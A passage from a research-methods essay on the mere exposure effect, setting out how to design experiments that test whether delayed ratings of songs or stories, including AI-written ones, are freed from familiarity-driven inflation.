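The main evidence that delay makes the exposure effect larger is the pattern that Szpunar and colleagues report from Bornstein's review. This pattern would count heavily against the simple test if delay caused the larger effects, but it comes from comparing different studies, and those that included a delay probably differed from the rest in other ways.

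Bornstein lists seven other features that affect the size of the effect: the type of material, its complexity, the order of presentation, the length of each exposure, whether participants recognize the items, the participants' age, and the maximum number of exposures. The order of presentation alone could produce a misleading result. Mrkva and Van Boven note that Bornstein found a moderate effect in experiments that mixed several items in one series, but no significant effect in those that showed each item in its own series.

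Suppose the true effect is 0.6 standard deviations with a mixed series and zero otherwise, whatever the delay. If 90% of the delayed studies but only half of the immediate ones used a mixed series, the delayed studies would average 0.54 and the immediate ones 0.30. Delay would appear to nearly double the effect, even though the difference came entirely from how many studies used a mixed series.

A reviewer can try to compare only studies that match on the other features, but there are rarely enough of them. Splitting each of the seven features into two levels gives 128 combinations, more than the 81 articles that the later review by Montoya and colleagues drew on.

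Studies that match on one important feature can still produce very different results. Mrkva and Van Boven compared experiments in which people had seen Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, average liking for these characters was 0.77 when the other characters in the series had appeared three times, 0.20 when some had appeared 81 times and −0.02 when some had appeared 243 times. The researchers warn that other differences between the experiments could have caused this variation. The spread of 0.79 points is larger than the 0.52-point difference between nine showings and one in their own experiment with a mixed series, so differences between experiments could easily hide an effect of delay.

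Random assignment avoids most of this. If a researcher shows everyone the same works in the same way, then randomly chooses who rates them that night and who rates them a week later, the two groups differ only by chance and by what happens during the week. We would learn more about delay from a modest experiment of this kind than from comparing many studies designed for other purposes.

In the review by Montoya and colleagues, the inverted U was associated with ratings taken after people had seen all the items. This result concerns when in a session people gave their ratings, so it doesn't establish what a week's delay would do. The inverted U was also associated with exposures shorter than ten seconds or longer than a minute. It's hard to think of a psychological reason for the curve to be missing between those durations, and the studies in that middle range may well have differed in other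 respects.

The inverted U suggests that the effect of delay varies with the number of exposures, as it did in the illustrative model, where a week's break mattered far more after 32 plays than after two. Averaging over studies with few and many exposures would give a figure in between, which might describe neither kind of study.

### How the results sort

| Over the delay, the effect of exposure | Evidence | What the simple test would conclude |
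|---|---|---|
| Faded, after raising liking | Melodies (Peretz and colleagues) | Some inflation, and the right amount only if the boost had gone completely and nothing else had changed |
| Faded, after lowering liking | Spices (Stang, 1975); salt and citral (Murphy) | Negative inflation, which is right if liking recovered fully |
| Did not detectably change | Shapes shown for 5 milliseconds (Seamon and colleagues); nonsense syllables after a short delay (Stang and colleagues) | No inflation, although repetition had raised liking |
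| Grew | Comparison across studies (Bornstein) | Negative inflation, although liking was too high at both ratings |

The table omits the excerpts of contemporary music because the titles changed between the two days, which makes the excerpts hard to place. The shapes could arguably go in the last row, since preference for them rose by 4.5 points in a week, but chance could easily account for the rise.

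Most of this evidence is old and comes from very few people. The experiments with shapes, syllables and tastes had 64, 36, 12 and 10 participants, and all date from 1983 or earlier. None of the studies in the table used a whole song, a painting or a story. The melodies are the closest to creative work, and the simple test did best with them. The idea that a delayed rating is more inflated than an immediate one is much weaker as an experimental finding than as a prediction. It depends on how quickly people get over their boredom with a particular kind of work, and the only experiments here that measured a recovery used tastes.

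## Setting up the test: exposures, delays and comparison groups

To test whether a delay removes inflation from ratings of a particular set of songs or stories, a researcher has to vary both the number of exposures and the length of the delay in the same experiment. The researcher also has to collect ratings from first encounters on every rating date as a baseline.

### Assigning exposures by chance

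Outside the laboratory, people mostly replay what they already like. Suppose 50 people would rate a song 6 and another 50 would rate it 3, however often they heard it. If the people who like it play it eight times and the rest play it once, those who played it eight times will rate it three points higher, even though repetition hasn't changed anyone's rating.

Streaming records mix the effect of repetition with differences between people who replay a lot and people who don't, because listeners choose when to carry on and when to stop. The curves in *Ex2Vec* (2023), a paper on music recommendation, have this problem. The paper reports that the probability of listening to new albums rises and then falls as a person's plays add up, whereas for classic rock it falls from the start. That fits the inverted U, since people's liking for classic rock may have peaked years ago.

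The researcher should therefore decide at random how often each person encounters each work, including zero times for some works. In *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues set the number of exposures in three experiments with 3,623 visitors to a research website. In one, people saw one made-up word 2, 3, 6 or 12 times and another once or never, and the researchers varied which word appeared more often, much as Zajonc had rotated his. A researcher with 40 songs can do the same, so that a song one person hears 20 times is new to someone else.

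### A fresh baseline on every date

Write *L*(*n*, *t*) for the mean rating that works get at delay *t* after *n* earlier exposures. The exposure effect at that delay is

*X*(*n*, *t*) = *L*(*n*, *t*) − *L*(0, *t*),

where *L*(0, *t*) is the first-encounter baseline, taken on the same date. The part of the immediate effect that has gone by then, *X*(*n*, 0) − *X*(*n*, *t*), is the transient boost. What remains, *X*(*n*, *t*), is the durable gain. If the effect grows during the delay, the transient boost is negative. Both quantities can include things that people have learned to appreciate in a work, so neither is a pure measure of inflation.

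The best model for such an experiment comes from research on belief rather than liking. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have read it before. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, had people sort 64 trivia statements by topic and then rate, from 1 to 7, the truth of 16 of them mixed with 16 new ones. The same people rated a fresh set of 16 old and 16 new statements after a day, a week and a month. The analysis included 567 people, 507 of whom gave ratings at one month.

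| Delay | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| 1 day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| 1 week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| 1 month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

Comparing the repeated statements with new ones shows that the effect was 0.68 at first and that a fifth of it remained a month later. With only the repeated statements, a researcher would have seen a drop of 0.52 over the month and taken that as the whole effect.

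A 2010 review discussed by Henderson and colleagues compared different studies of this effect and found it about equally large at every delay: 0.48 standard deviations within a day, 0.43 within a week and 0.48 after that. But when the same people rated statements at every delay, the effect shrank by four-fifths. This is another reason to be wary of Bornstein's comparison across studies, which suggested that delay increases the effect on liking. The decline itself may not carry over to songs, since people don't get bored of a trivia statement after reading it once.

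The ratings of new statements hardly moved in that experiment, but a researcher can't count on this. Suppose people have heard some songs eight times and rate them 6 tonight and 5 next week, while they rate unheard songs 4 and then 3.4. Perhaps they are in a worse mood the second time, or have become stricter. The simple test gives one point of inflation. But ratings of unheard songs also fell by 0.6, so that much of the drop had nothing to do with earlier exposure. The exposure effect has only gone from 2 points to 1.6, so most of it is still in the later rating.

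Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, present the before-and-after comparison without a control group as a "bad example". Mood, changing standards and regression to the mean can all make its results misleading. They illustrate regression to the mean with invented test scores that average 10 both times, with a correlation of 0.5. Although the class as a whole hasn't changed, students who scored 7 the first time average 8.5 the second time, because very low scores are partly due to bad luck, which doesn't usually recur.

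Songs chosen for their high ratings tend to score lower when they are rated again, just as songs chosen for their low ratings tend to score higher. If songs average 4 and the two ratings have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, songs that got a 6 tonight will average 5 next week even if nobody's liking has changed. A developer who retests only the top-rated songs would wrongly conclude that exposure had inflated their ratings by a point. Comparing them with a baseline of unheard songs doesn't correct the error, because the unheard songs weren't chosen for high ratings. To avoid it, the researcher has to choose the works and assign their exposures before anyone in the study rates them, then keep all of them in the analysis.

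The mix of works that people rate together can also affect the result. *Mix me a list* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2009) compared ratings of repeated and new items in mixed and separate lists. According to Chenier (2010), in *On the Cognitive Origins of Aesthetic Pleasure*, it found a mere exposure effect only when both kinds of item appeared in the same list. If one group rates only familiar songs and another rates only new ones, their ratings might therefore show no difference, even if both groups would prefer the familiar songs in a mixed list. The safest choice is a mix like the one people will face when their ratings are used.

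With a mixed list, hearing many songs from one system may also raise liking for its other songs, as repeated shapes raised liking for unseen ones in experiments by Monahan and colleagues. This would inflate the baseline, and subtracting it would hide part of the effect. Ratings from a separate group of newcomers who have spent the same time with other music can show whether this has happened.

### The extra exposure that a rating adds

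Listeners have to hear a song to rate it, so every rating adds an exposure. This distorts the baseline most. Suppose, as in the earlier arithmetic, that each doubling of plays adds two-thirds of a point and that nothing fades. One evening, a listener gives a 6 to a song on its eighth play and a 4 to a song on its first. A week later she rates both again. The familiar song, now on its ninth play, gets 6.11, and the other, on its second, gets 4.67. The gap has shrunk from 2 points to 1.45, which looks like fading but happens because one more play raises the new song's rating more than the familiar song's.

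People may also remember their first rating and try to be consistent. Henderson and colleagues avoided both problems by never asking anyone to rate the same statement twice. Everyone took four tests, but each old statement appeared in only one of them, and every test had its own new statements. For most purposes, the best arrangement is to have each person rate works on several dates but rate each work only once.

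Still, the simple test relies on two ratings of the same work, so it's useful to know how much the first changes the second. To measure this, the researcher needs three groups:

| Group | Evening of the last exposure | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate only | Rates | Does not rate |
| Delayed only | Does not rate | Rates |
| Both times | Rates | Rates |

Each group should rate both heard and unheard works. Any difference between the ratings that the "both times" and "delayed only" groups give a week later comes from the earlier rating session. If the difference is larger for unheard works than for heard ones, the first rating has also distorted the exposure effect. This design adapts one that Solomon introduced in 1949, in which some people take a test before the treatment and others don't.

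The earlier session involved both hearing the song and judging it. To separate the effects of the two, the researcher can play some songs to the "delayed only" group one more time that evening without asking for a rating. Campbell and Stanley admire Solomon's plan but suggest that its benefits may not justify more than twice the effort. A sensible compromise is to have most people rate each work once and a smaller group rate it twice.

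### How many exposures, and how long a wait

If liking rises and then falls, testing only two exposure counts can be misleading. In Szpunar and colleagues' study, people who listened closely to orchestral excerpts liked them most after eight plays. After 32 plays, they liked them about as much as excerpts they hadn't heard before. A study comparing only zero and 32 plays would have missed the peak.

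Even three exposure counts aren't quite enough to test the shape of the curve. According to *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), Montoya and colleagues fitted their curves by predicting each study's mean ratings from the number of exposures and its square. A curve of that kind passes exactly through any three points, so it takes a fourth count to show that the shape is wrong. The squared term can also be negative when liking rises and levels off without falling. To establish a fall, the researcher needs lower ratings at the highest count than at a middle one.

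The number of exposures needed before liking falls will depend on the material. Van Dessel and colleagues note that the exposure effect usually starts to shrink after about 10 to 20 presentations, but people may tire more slowly of works they encounter over several days. Using simple works won't guarantee a fall either. *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* tested the hypothesis that repetition would raise liking for complex music and lower it for simple music, but liking rose for both. A small pilot study with immediate ratings is the surest way to find out whether the highest number of exposures is enough to make liking fall.

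The study needs both short and long delays. In the truth experiment, more than half of the month's decline happened on the first day, so a first follow-up at one week would not have shown how early it came. The last rating should come after boredom has had time to fade. People had hardly recovered from 20 plays of their favourite chorus after three weeks, so for songs a two-month delay is more cautious than a one-month delay. Campbell and Stanley recommend follow-ups at one month, six months and a year for research on teaching, and a researcher who suspects that familiarity lasts could use the same schedule.

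People drop out of long studies, and more may drop out of one group than another. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022), people received either more or less varied recommendations of electronic music for twelve weeks. Attitudes seemed to change more in the group with more varied recommendations, but the researchers attributed this to unequal dropout. Having the same people rate heard and unheard works on each date gives some protection, because anyone who drops out is then missing from both sets of ratings. Payment also helps keep people in the study. Henderson and colleagues paid nothing until people had finished the second session, and gave a bonus to those who completed all four.

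### Keeping the exposures natural

What people do during an exposure can matter as much as how often it happens. Kirby (2014), in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, showed students eight letters nine times each and had them keep four in mind throughout. The students later preferred those four by about a third of a standard deviation, whether the exposure task was to press a key for those letters or for the other four. All eight letters appeared equally often, so the preference must have come from the rehearsal.

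A researcher who asks people to memorize songs or count instruments is measuring a different effect from that of ordinary listening. Kirby lists some less intrusive methods. In one study, brand logos appeared in the corner of the slides during psychology lectures. In another, melodies played while people did mathematics and language exercises. A similar method would suit songs that an audience would hear in the background. For stories, people should read at their own pace.

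It also helps not to mention memory before people give their ratings. In *Listen, Learn, Like!*, listeners learned of the memory test only after rating the melodies, and they preferred the ones they had heard most often.

The spacing of the exposures and the mix of other works in the series should also resemble ordinary use, because boredom depends on spacing and the rise in liking may depend on how often the other works appear. Delay is measured from the last exposure, so it can differ between works when the plays are spread out. The researcher can prevent this by playing every work the listeners have heard one last time on the same day.

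The setting, including any titles or pictures, should stay the same from exposure to rating, since a change in setting can be mistaken for an effect of time. In *Eliminating the mere exposure effect through changes in context*, people repeatedly saw faces and shapes, each paired with a nonsense word. They then preferred the familiar faces and shapes to new ones, but rearranging the pairs or introducing a new word disrupted the preference.

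### Telling people what they have heard

If people correct for familiarity only while they remember the exposures, reminding them should make them correct for it again. The researcher can test this by telling one group, before each rating, how many times they have encountered the work.

Campbell and Stanley recount a finding by Carl Hovland and his associates that a discredited speaker didn't persuade listeners at first but could do so a month later, unless something reminded them who the speaker was. A reminder of old exposures might likewise reduce their influence on liking.

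Evidence is mixed on whether people's beliefs about what they have seen before affect their liking, and Chenier describes two similar experiments from 1994 with different results. Bornstein and D'Agostino showed people images for long enough to see them clearly, then told some that every image they were about to rate was old and others that every image was new. The "all old" group liked the repeated images less than the "all new" group did, as discounting predicts, and the two groups liked the unseen images equally. Lee did much the same and found that the belief did not affect ratings of the repeated images, but people who thought everything was old rated the unseen images slightly higher.

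Chenier suspected that people were reacting to what the experimenter had told them, so he didn't tell his 40 students which dot patterns were old. Half of them rated mostly old patterns (five of every six), and the other half rated mostly new ones in the same proportion. Both groups rated their liking for the central pattern of a familiar family at 5.88 on a nine-point scale. The central pattern of an unfamiliar family got 5.59 from students who saw mostly old patterns and 5.08 from those who saw mostly new ones, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

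These results match Lee's, but they are weak evidence about discounting because the students had seen only variants of the central patterns and Chenier did not ask them what they believed. His experiment does show why a reminded group must also rate unheard works. In all three experiments, the exposure effect was smaller when people had reason to think that everything was old. Only separate ratings of the repeated and new items show whether ratings fell for the former or rose for the latter.

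Van Dessel and colleagues asked people at the end how often they had seen each word or brand. They measured liking mainly through automatic reactions, such as how quickly people could sort a word together with pleasant ones. The exposure effect was more robust among people who remembered the counts accurately, which is the opposite of what discounting predicts. But paying more attention may have made people both remember the counts better and like the words more. Randomly choosing whom to remind of the exposures avoids that problem.

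People who read that they have heard a song 20 times may also think they are supposed to be tired of it. Immediate ratings can help detect this effect. On the evening of the last exposure, people already have a fair idea of what they have heard, so a reminder adds little information. If the reminder lowers ratings of familiar songs as much that evening as it does two months later, suggestion is the more likely explanation. If it lowers them only after two months, it has probably restored a correction for repeated exposure that people had stopped making.

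### Checking that exposure did anything

The test can't show much about delay if the exposures never changed liking. Jason Chow and colleagues found no such change in their experiments with faces. Young reports that the researchers hoped photographs of staff and residents might help people settle into care homes, and first wanted to know whether exposure works better on older adults.

The younger participants were aged 18 to 35 and the older ones about 65 to 80. In each experiment they saw 24 faces, some more often than others, and identified the person's gender each time as an attention check. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would like each of 48 people, half of them new. The ratings gave substantial evidence against an effect of repetition, and excluding people who had done badly on the gender task did not change this result.

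The experiments seem large enough to detect a moderate effect. Each had 100 participants, which gives a within-person comparison an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.28 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is how much that difference varies from person to person. Chow's team also points out that both age groups preferred the younger faces, so the procedure could detect an effect on liking. This is weaker evidence than the sample size, because the preference for young faces may be much larger than a typical exposure effect.

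If repeated exposure didn't increase liking for songs or stories, there would be no inflation for a delay to remove. But finding no effect in the immediate ratings isn't enough to show this, because boredom or discounting may be hiding one. Henderson and colleagues cite an experiment that found no effect of repetition on belief after ten minutes but an effect of about half a standard deviation after a week. Another experiment found a larger effect after a few minutes than after a week. The researcher should conclude that exposure did nothing only if she can rule out a worthwhile effect at every number of exposures and every delay.

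### A protocol for 40 short works

This plan uses either 40 AI-written songs of about 30 seconds or 40 stories of about 100 words, but not both. The numbers are a starting point, and the size of each group depends on the smallest effect that would matter.

1. **Choose the works.** Have a separate panel rate a larger pool on first encounter, and drop works with average ratings close to either end of the seven-point scale, since those have little room to move.

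2. **Assign the exposures.** Use five counts (0, 1, 3, 8 and 20) and four rating dates (the final evening of exposures, then one day, one week and eight weeks later). This gives 20 combinations, with two works in each. Divide the works at random into 20 pairs and make 20 versions of the schedule, so that every pair passes through every combination. Each group should then contain a multiple of 20 people.

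3. **Run the exposures over eight days.** Play each of the 32 heard works once on day 8, and spread their remaining 224 plays evenly over days 1 to 7. That makes 32 plays a day. Add eight plays a day of other works, each of which appears only once, for a session of about 20 minutes. Keep titles, pictures and equipment the same throughout, and don't mention memory or repetition.

4. **Collect the ratings.** On each date, people hear or read ten works in random order, two from each exposure count, and rate each one from 1 to 7 straight afterwards. Except in the group that rates twice, nobody rates the same work more than once.

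5. **Assign people to groups at random, before the first exposure.**

| Group | What differs | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Main | Nothing | The exposure effect at each count and date |
| Rates twice | After one week, rates the same ten works as on the final evening | How much an earlier rating changes a later one |
| Reminded | Sees the true number of earlier exposures before each rating | Whether knowing about the exposures lowers the effect |
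| Newcomers | Hears and rates 32 human-made works in place of the 32 heard AI-written ones | Whether familiarity with the system's style has raised the baseline |

6. **Ask about memory last.** After the final rating, have people estimate how often they had encountered each of that day's ten works. Asking sooner could reveal the purpose of the study.

7. **Try it out first.** Run days 1 to 8 and the immediate ratings with a small group. If liking is still rising at 20 exposures, raise the top count.

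8. **Calculate the exposure effect.** For each date and each count above zero, subtract the main group's average rating of unheard works from its average rating of works at that count. If the newcomers rate unheard AI-written works lower than the main group does, subtract the newcomers' average instead.

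## Controlling what happens between the first rating and the second

The protocol controls what people hear up to the last evening of exposures, but not what they hear, learn or think about in the following weeks. Suppose the listener who rated a song 6 tonight rates it 5 next week. Her familiarity has faded, which lowers her rating by 0.8 of a point. She has thought about the lyrics and decided they are cleverer than she thought, which adds 0.2. She has also learned that an AI system wrote the song, which subtracts 0.7, and heard it twice in a café, which adds 0.3. The simple test would attribute the whole one-point drop to fading inflation.

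A delayed rating can differ from an immediate one because time has passed, or because the rater has reflected on the work, received new information, or encountered it again. Subtracting the first-encounter baseline doesn't separate these causes, because people can't reflect on or replay a song they haven't heard before.

| Source of change | How to hold it constant | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
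| Time | Give everyone the same interval | Assign different intervals at random |
| Reflection | Ask for a rating only, without reasons | Have a random group analyse the work before rating it again |
| New information | Hide the maker's name, reviews and other people's ratings | Give the information to a random group |
| Another encounter | Use unreleased works and withdraw access to them | Leave some works available, chosen at random, and count the plays |

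A researcher can't isolate the effect of time, because people can't spend the week between ratings doing nothing. But she can keep the interval at a week and vary one of the other three things to see how much of the change in ratings it explains.

### Reflection without a delay

Ratings can shift within minutes if people analyse the work between the first rating and the second. Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, had 115 people each read one AI-written story of about 400 words and rate their enjoyment of it and its creativity from 1 to 7. The readers then scored the story on 11 components, such as emotional impact, surprise and logical coherence, and rated its creativity again. Creativity ratings rose by 0.30 for stories in a cold, clinical style and fell by 0.21 for melancholic ones.

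The median session lasted 4.5 minutes, so the readers reflected between the two ratings but did not wait long. If they had scored the components and given their second rating a week later, the same changes in their ratings would have looked like effects of time. Averaging across the two styles would have hidden these changes, because they nearly cancel out.

The sizes of the rise and fall are uncertain because each style had about 29 readers. If individual changes had a standard deviation of one point, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.7 for the rise and from −0.6 to 0.2 for the fall. Everyone scored the components, so there was no comparison group that simply rated a story twice. The second question was also worded differently, asking whether readers "still" considered the story creative after reflection.

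The readers also rated their enjoyment only once, and enjoyment seems to depend on different things than creativity ratings do. Empathy with the characters was the strongest predictor of enjoyment but had almost no effect on creativity ratings. Reflection might therefore change liking by a different amount than it changes creativity ratings, or in the opposite direction.

An experiment with posters suggests that a more considered rating is not necessarily more accurate. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, had students evaluate two types of poster and choose one to take home. Half of them first explained why they liked or disliked the posters. According to Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), the other half explained why they had chosen their degree subject, and 95 percent of them took a Monet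 or a Van Gogh rather than a humorous poster. The students who had explained their taste in posters chose differently, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who look for reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words.

The question about degree subjects is a useful model for a control task because it makes people think about something other than the work. To separate the effects of reflection and delay, a researcher could have half the participants score a story's components while the others answer equally long questions on another topic. Within each half, she would randomly choose who rates the story again immediately and who waits a week. People will still think about some works during the week, which she can't prevent but can ask about after the last rating.

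### New information

The effect of new information is clearest where people can find out that they were wrong. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation on five-point scales soon after it ends. If they later open an email on the same topic with similar wording, the extension shows them the original exchange and asks them to rate it again. Eight people used it for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and they rated 71 of these a second time, on average 44 hours after the first.

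Trust changed in 40 of the follow-ups, falling in 32 and rising in 8. The overall decline was statistically significant (*p* = .045), but this is weak evidence because the researchers tested five qualities. Five independent tests would have about a 23 percent chance of producing at least one result below .05 by luck.

The 71 follow-ups are also less informative than their number suggests. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were decreases, yet the *p*-value was .068, which is what the usual approximation for this test gives when four people's ratings all move in the same direction. The researchers presumably compared one average per person, which is sensible, but it means the result depends on very few people.

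In interviews, participants credited their changes of mind to trying the advice, checking it elsewhere or piecing together what they had originally asked, more than to the passage of time. One had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT had told them, then learned that the policy had been repealed. The study can't test these explanations because the extension asked for a second rating only after a related email, so time, news and a second reading all coincided. Asking for some second ratings at random times, whether or not an email had arrived, would have helped to separate their effects.

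The study establishes that people can revise their ratings of practical advice within two days, and it gives some plausible reasons. It can't show how common this is among other users, and it offers little evidence about art, since more than two-thirds of the captured conversations concerned homework. Training systems on feedback given in hindsight is appealing because an answer about homework, unlike a melody, can turn out to be false.

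People can still learn things that change how they hear a song, such as who wrote it, what a lyric refers to, or that the composer borrowed the tune. Some of this gives them good reason to like the song more or less, so the resulting change in the rating doesn't measure inflation. The researcher should give people such information before the first rating or withhold it until after the last. At the end, she should ask what they found out on their own.

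### A remembered verdict or a renewed experience

Gebreegziabher and colleagues showed people the original answer again before asking for a second rating. A rating given after a fresh reading or hearing measures people's new experience of the work, whereas a rating from memory measures the verdict they remember.

A listener's overall rating of a song summarizes her experience of it, even when she gives the rating as soon as the song ends. In *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* (2014), 54 students rated the intensity of their emotions from moment to moment as they listened to unfamiliar songs, then rated each song overall. The overall ratings mostly followed the average of the moment-to-moment ratings, with extra weight on the peaks and the ending. A week later, a listener may remember little beyond that summary, or only the number she gave. If she rates the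 song 6 again from memory, the simple test will show no inflation, although she might enjoy the song less if she heard it again.

People also tend to underestimate how much they will enjoy repeating an activity. *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) reports seven studies, with 3,356 participants, that compared people who predicted their enjoyment of a repeat with others who repeated the activity. The predictions were too low for a museum exhibit, a film and a video game. According to Chicago Booth, people who went round the exhibit a second time enjoyed it as much as the first time, although others had expected a drop. Asking "How much would you enjoy hearing this again?" is therefore a poor substitute for playing the song again. The studies tested predictions, so they don't show that remembered ratings are too low.

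One drawback of playing a song again to rate it is that the listener may notice new things and appreciate it more. O'Brien found more support for this explanation of why people enjoy repeats than for the idea that they enjoy the ease of familiar material.

To test for inflation, it is better to have listeners hear the song when they rate it than to have them rate it from memory. They can't rate a song from memory before they have heard it, so memory ratings have no first-encounter baseline. A researcher could compare songs played 20 times with songs played once, but she would miss any effect of the first play. Fluency, the ease with which a listener takes in the music, may also have less effect on a rating from memory because no music is playing.

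On each rating date, the researcher could ask people to rate some works from memory and others after a fresh encounter, with works randomly assigned to each condition. If songs played 20 times were rated higher than songs played once, but only when people heard them again before rating, ease of listening would be a likely explanation. To rate a song from memory, people would need a cue, such as a title they saw at every play.

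### Why forgotten works have to stay in

Rating from memory also creates a selection problem, because people don't forget works at random. Stalinski and Schellenberg (2013), in *Listeners Remember Music They Like*, played students 24 unfamiliar 15-second excerpts and had them rate how much they liked each one. Later the students heard the same excerpts mixed with 24 new ones and said which they had heard before and how sure they were. The researchers combined these answers into a recognition score from 1 (certain the excerpt was new) to 10 (certain it was old).

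| Time until the memory test | Liked excerpts | Disliked excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 minutes | 8.16 | 7.31 |
| 24 hours | 8.11 | 7.13 |

Different students took part at each delay, and the recognition advantage for liked excerpts was about the same in both groups. The students seem to have remembered liked excerpts better. A greater readiness to call liked music "old" probably doesn't explain the advantage, because in a later experiment students gave similar recognition scores to excerpts they had never heard, whether they liked them or not.

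An analysis of only the remembered works would therefore include too many that people liked from the start. Suppose a listener gives 20 songs a 6 and another 20 a 2, for an average of 4. A week later she remembers 16 of the songs she liked and 12 of those she disliked, and she would rate every song exactly as before. The 28 songs she remembers average 4.29, so her liking seems to have grown by 0.29 points even though none of her ratings has changed.

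The size of this error depends on the number of exposures. After 20 plays, people will probably remember nearly every song, so few drop out. After one play, they may forget many of the songs they didn't like, which raises the average rating of the rest. Leaving out forgotten songs would make songs played once seem better liked and shrink the apparent effect of repetition.

If participants hear the works again for the second rating, the researcher should have them rate every assigned work and keep all the works in the analysis, whether or not anyone recognizes them. If participants rate from memory, the researcher should include "I don't remember it" as an answer and report how often it was chosen at each exposure count. She can then play the forgotten works and collect separate ratings of them.

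### Plays outside the study

The simplest way to prevent outside exposure is to use works that participants cannot find elsewhere, such as unreleased AI-written songs. If the songs are public, the researcher can ask participants after the final rating how often they heard each one during the interval, or check their listening records if they agree to share them.

Dropping the songs that people replayed would lower the delayed average even if nobody's liking had changed, because people mostly replay songs they like. A better check is to leave a random half of the songs available in an app for the week and withdraw the other half. Comparing all the available songs with all the withdrawn ones, including any that people never replayed, shows how access affected the ratings.

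A song can keep playing in someone's head after it has been withdrawn. In *Repetition and recency increases involuntary musical imagery of previously unfamiliar songs*, 36 people heard a new song two or six times, and the researchers sampled their experiences over the next three days. The song came to mind more when people had heard it more often or more recently. Songs with 20 plays may therefore come to mind more during the interval than songs with one, which could keep them familiar or prolong the boredom. The only practical check is to ask people, again after the rating, how often each song had run through their heads.

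### Other people's opinions

Social influence can look like a temporary boost from exposure. The Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days* describes an experiment by Yi Huang, Keith Kendrick and Rongjun Yu in which Chinese students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces on an eight-point scale. After each rating, they saw the supposed average rating of 200 other students, usually one to three points higher or lower than their own. When the students rated the faces again one or three days later, their ratings had shifted towards the group's. The researchers found no such shift after seven days or three months.

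Suppose a music app shows that other listeners gave a song 6.5 just before a listener rates it. If social influence fades for ratings of songs as it does for ratings of faces, that number could raise tonight's rating but have no detectable effect next week. A researcher who only compared the two ratings would mistake the drop for inflation from repeated plays. To prevent this, she should hide scores, play counts and comments at both ratings and recruit people who don't know one another. If she has to test inside an app that displays scores, she can hide them from a random group and check whether that group's ratings drop less.

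### People who do not return

Having each person rate both heard and unheard works doesn't fully prevent dropout from biasing the comparison, because the exposure effect may differ between people who drop out and people who return. Suppose that at the first rating the effect is 1.2 points among the 60 people who will return and 0.4 among the 40 who won't, which averages 0.88. At the second rating, a week later, the effect among the 60 is 1.0. Comparing all 100 people at the first rating with the 60 at the second suggests that the effect grew from 0.88 to 1.0, when among those 60 it shrank from 1.2 to 1.0.

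To check whether people who return differ from those who don't, the researcher should have everyone rate some works on the first evening, then calculate that evening's exposure effect separately for each group. If the effects differ, she can compare ratings across dates using only the people who returned, but her result then applies only to people like them.

Some people return for later sessions but don't pay attention. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people who answer the same questions many times may become faster and more careless. In one study it cites, implausibly fast answers rose from 3 to 8 percent over 49 assessments in a week. If those answers were random, they would contain no exposure effect on average, so a true effect of 1 point would appear as 0.97 at the start and 0.92 at the end. Four rating sessions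 should cause less fatigue than 49, but it takes little effort to record how long each answer takes and to include an attention check in every session.

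## Telling lasting appreciation from lasting familiarity

Suppose listeners hear a song eight times, and eight weeks later they rate it a point higher than people hearing it for the first time. A good mood or any other passing boost has had two months to wear off, but the gain could still come from lasting familiarity rather than appreciation. In a study by Seamon and colleagues, students still preferred certain shapes a week after seeing them too briefly to find anything in them to appreciate.

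Two ratings, however far apart, can't show whether a lasting gain in liking came from appreciation or familiarity. Other observations can help, although each has more than one possible explanation.

| Observation | Why it suggests appreciation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Some works gain more than others after equally many exposures | The number of exposures can't explain the difference | Some works are stranger at first and gain more from becoming familiar |
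| People choose the work again without a prompt | They presumably expect to enjoy it | Habit, attachment, or a playlist that happened to include it |
| People can say what they came to notice | They know something about the work that newcomers don't | People can invent reasons for a liking that has another cause |

### Unequal gains from equal exposure

If listeners hear songs A and B eight times each, and eight weeks later rate A 1.5 points above its first-encounter baseline and B 0.5 points above its own, perhaps they found more in A.

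The listeners may also have found song A less familiar than song B at the start. If liking rises with the logarithm of exposure, as Zajonc found, each doubling of encounters adds about the same amount. Suppose it adds two-thirds of a point, and the listeners learn nothing about either song. A resembles nothing they know, so going from the first play to the eighth doubles their encounters three times and adds 2 points. B sounds so much like other songs that its first play has the effect of an eighth. Seven more plays take it from 8 to 15, which is less than one doubling and adds only 0.6 points, so familiarity alone produces a gap of 1.4 points.

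A fair comparison therefore needs works that people found about equally likeable and equally unusual at first. The researcher can ask a separate panel to rate both qualities and then match the works on those ratings. Matching matters most for research on innovative designs, because they are more unusual than ordinary ones.

### The Repeated Evaluation Technique

People often dislike an unusual design at first but come to like it later. Carbon and Leder (2005), in *The Repeated Evaluation Technique (RET)*, introduced a way to produce that change within a single study. In their experiment with car designs, the innovative ones became more attractive, but the ordinary ones, which started out relatively attractive, did not.

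Gerger, Leder and colleagues (2011), in *When the Others Matter*, repeated the procedure with 27 psychology students and 18 realistic grey pictures of car interiors, half of them innovative. It has three steps:

1. People rate every interior from 1 to 7 for attractiveness, then for innovativeness.
2. They rate every interior on 25 more scales, such as elegant, tacky, cluttered, futuristic and easily operated. The order of the scales varies from person to person.
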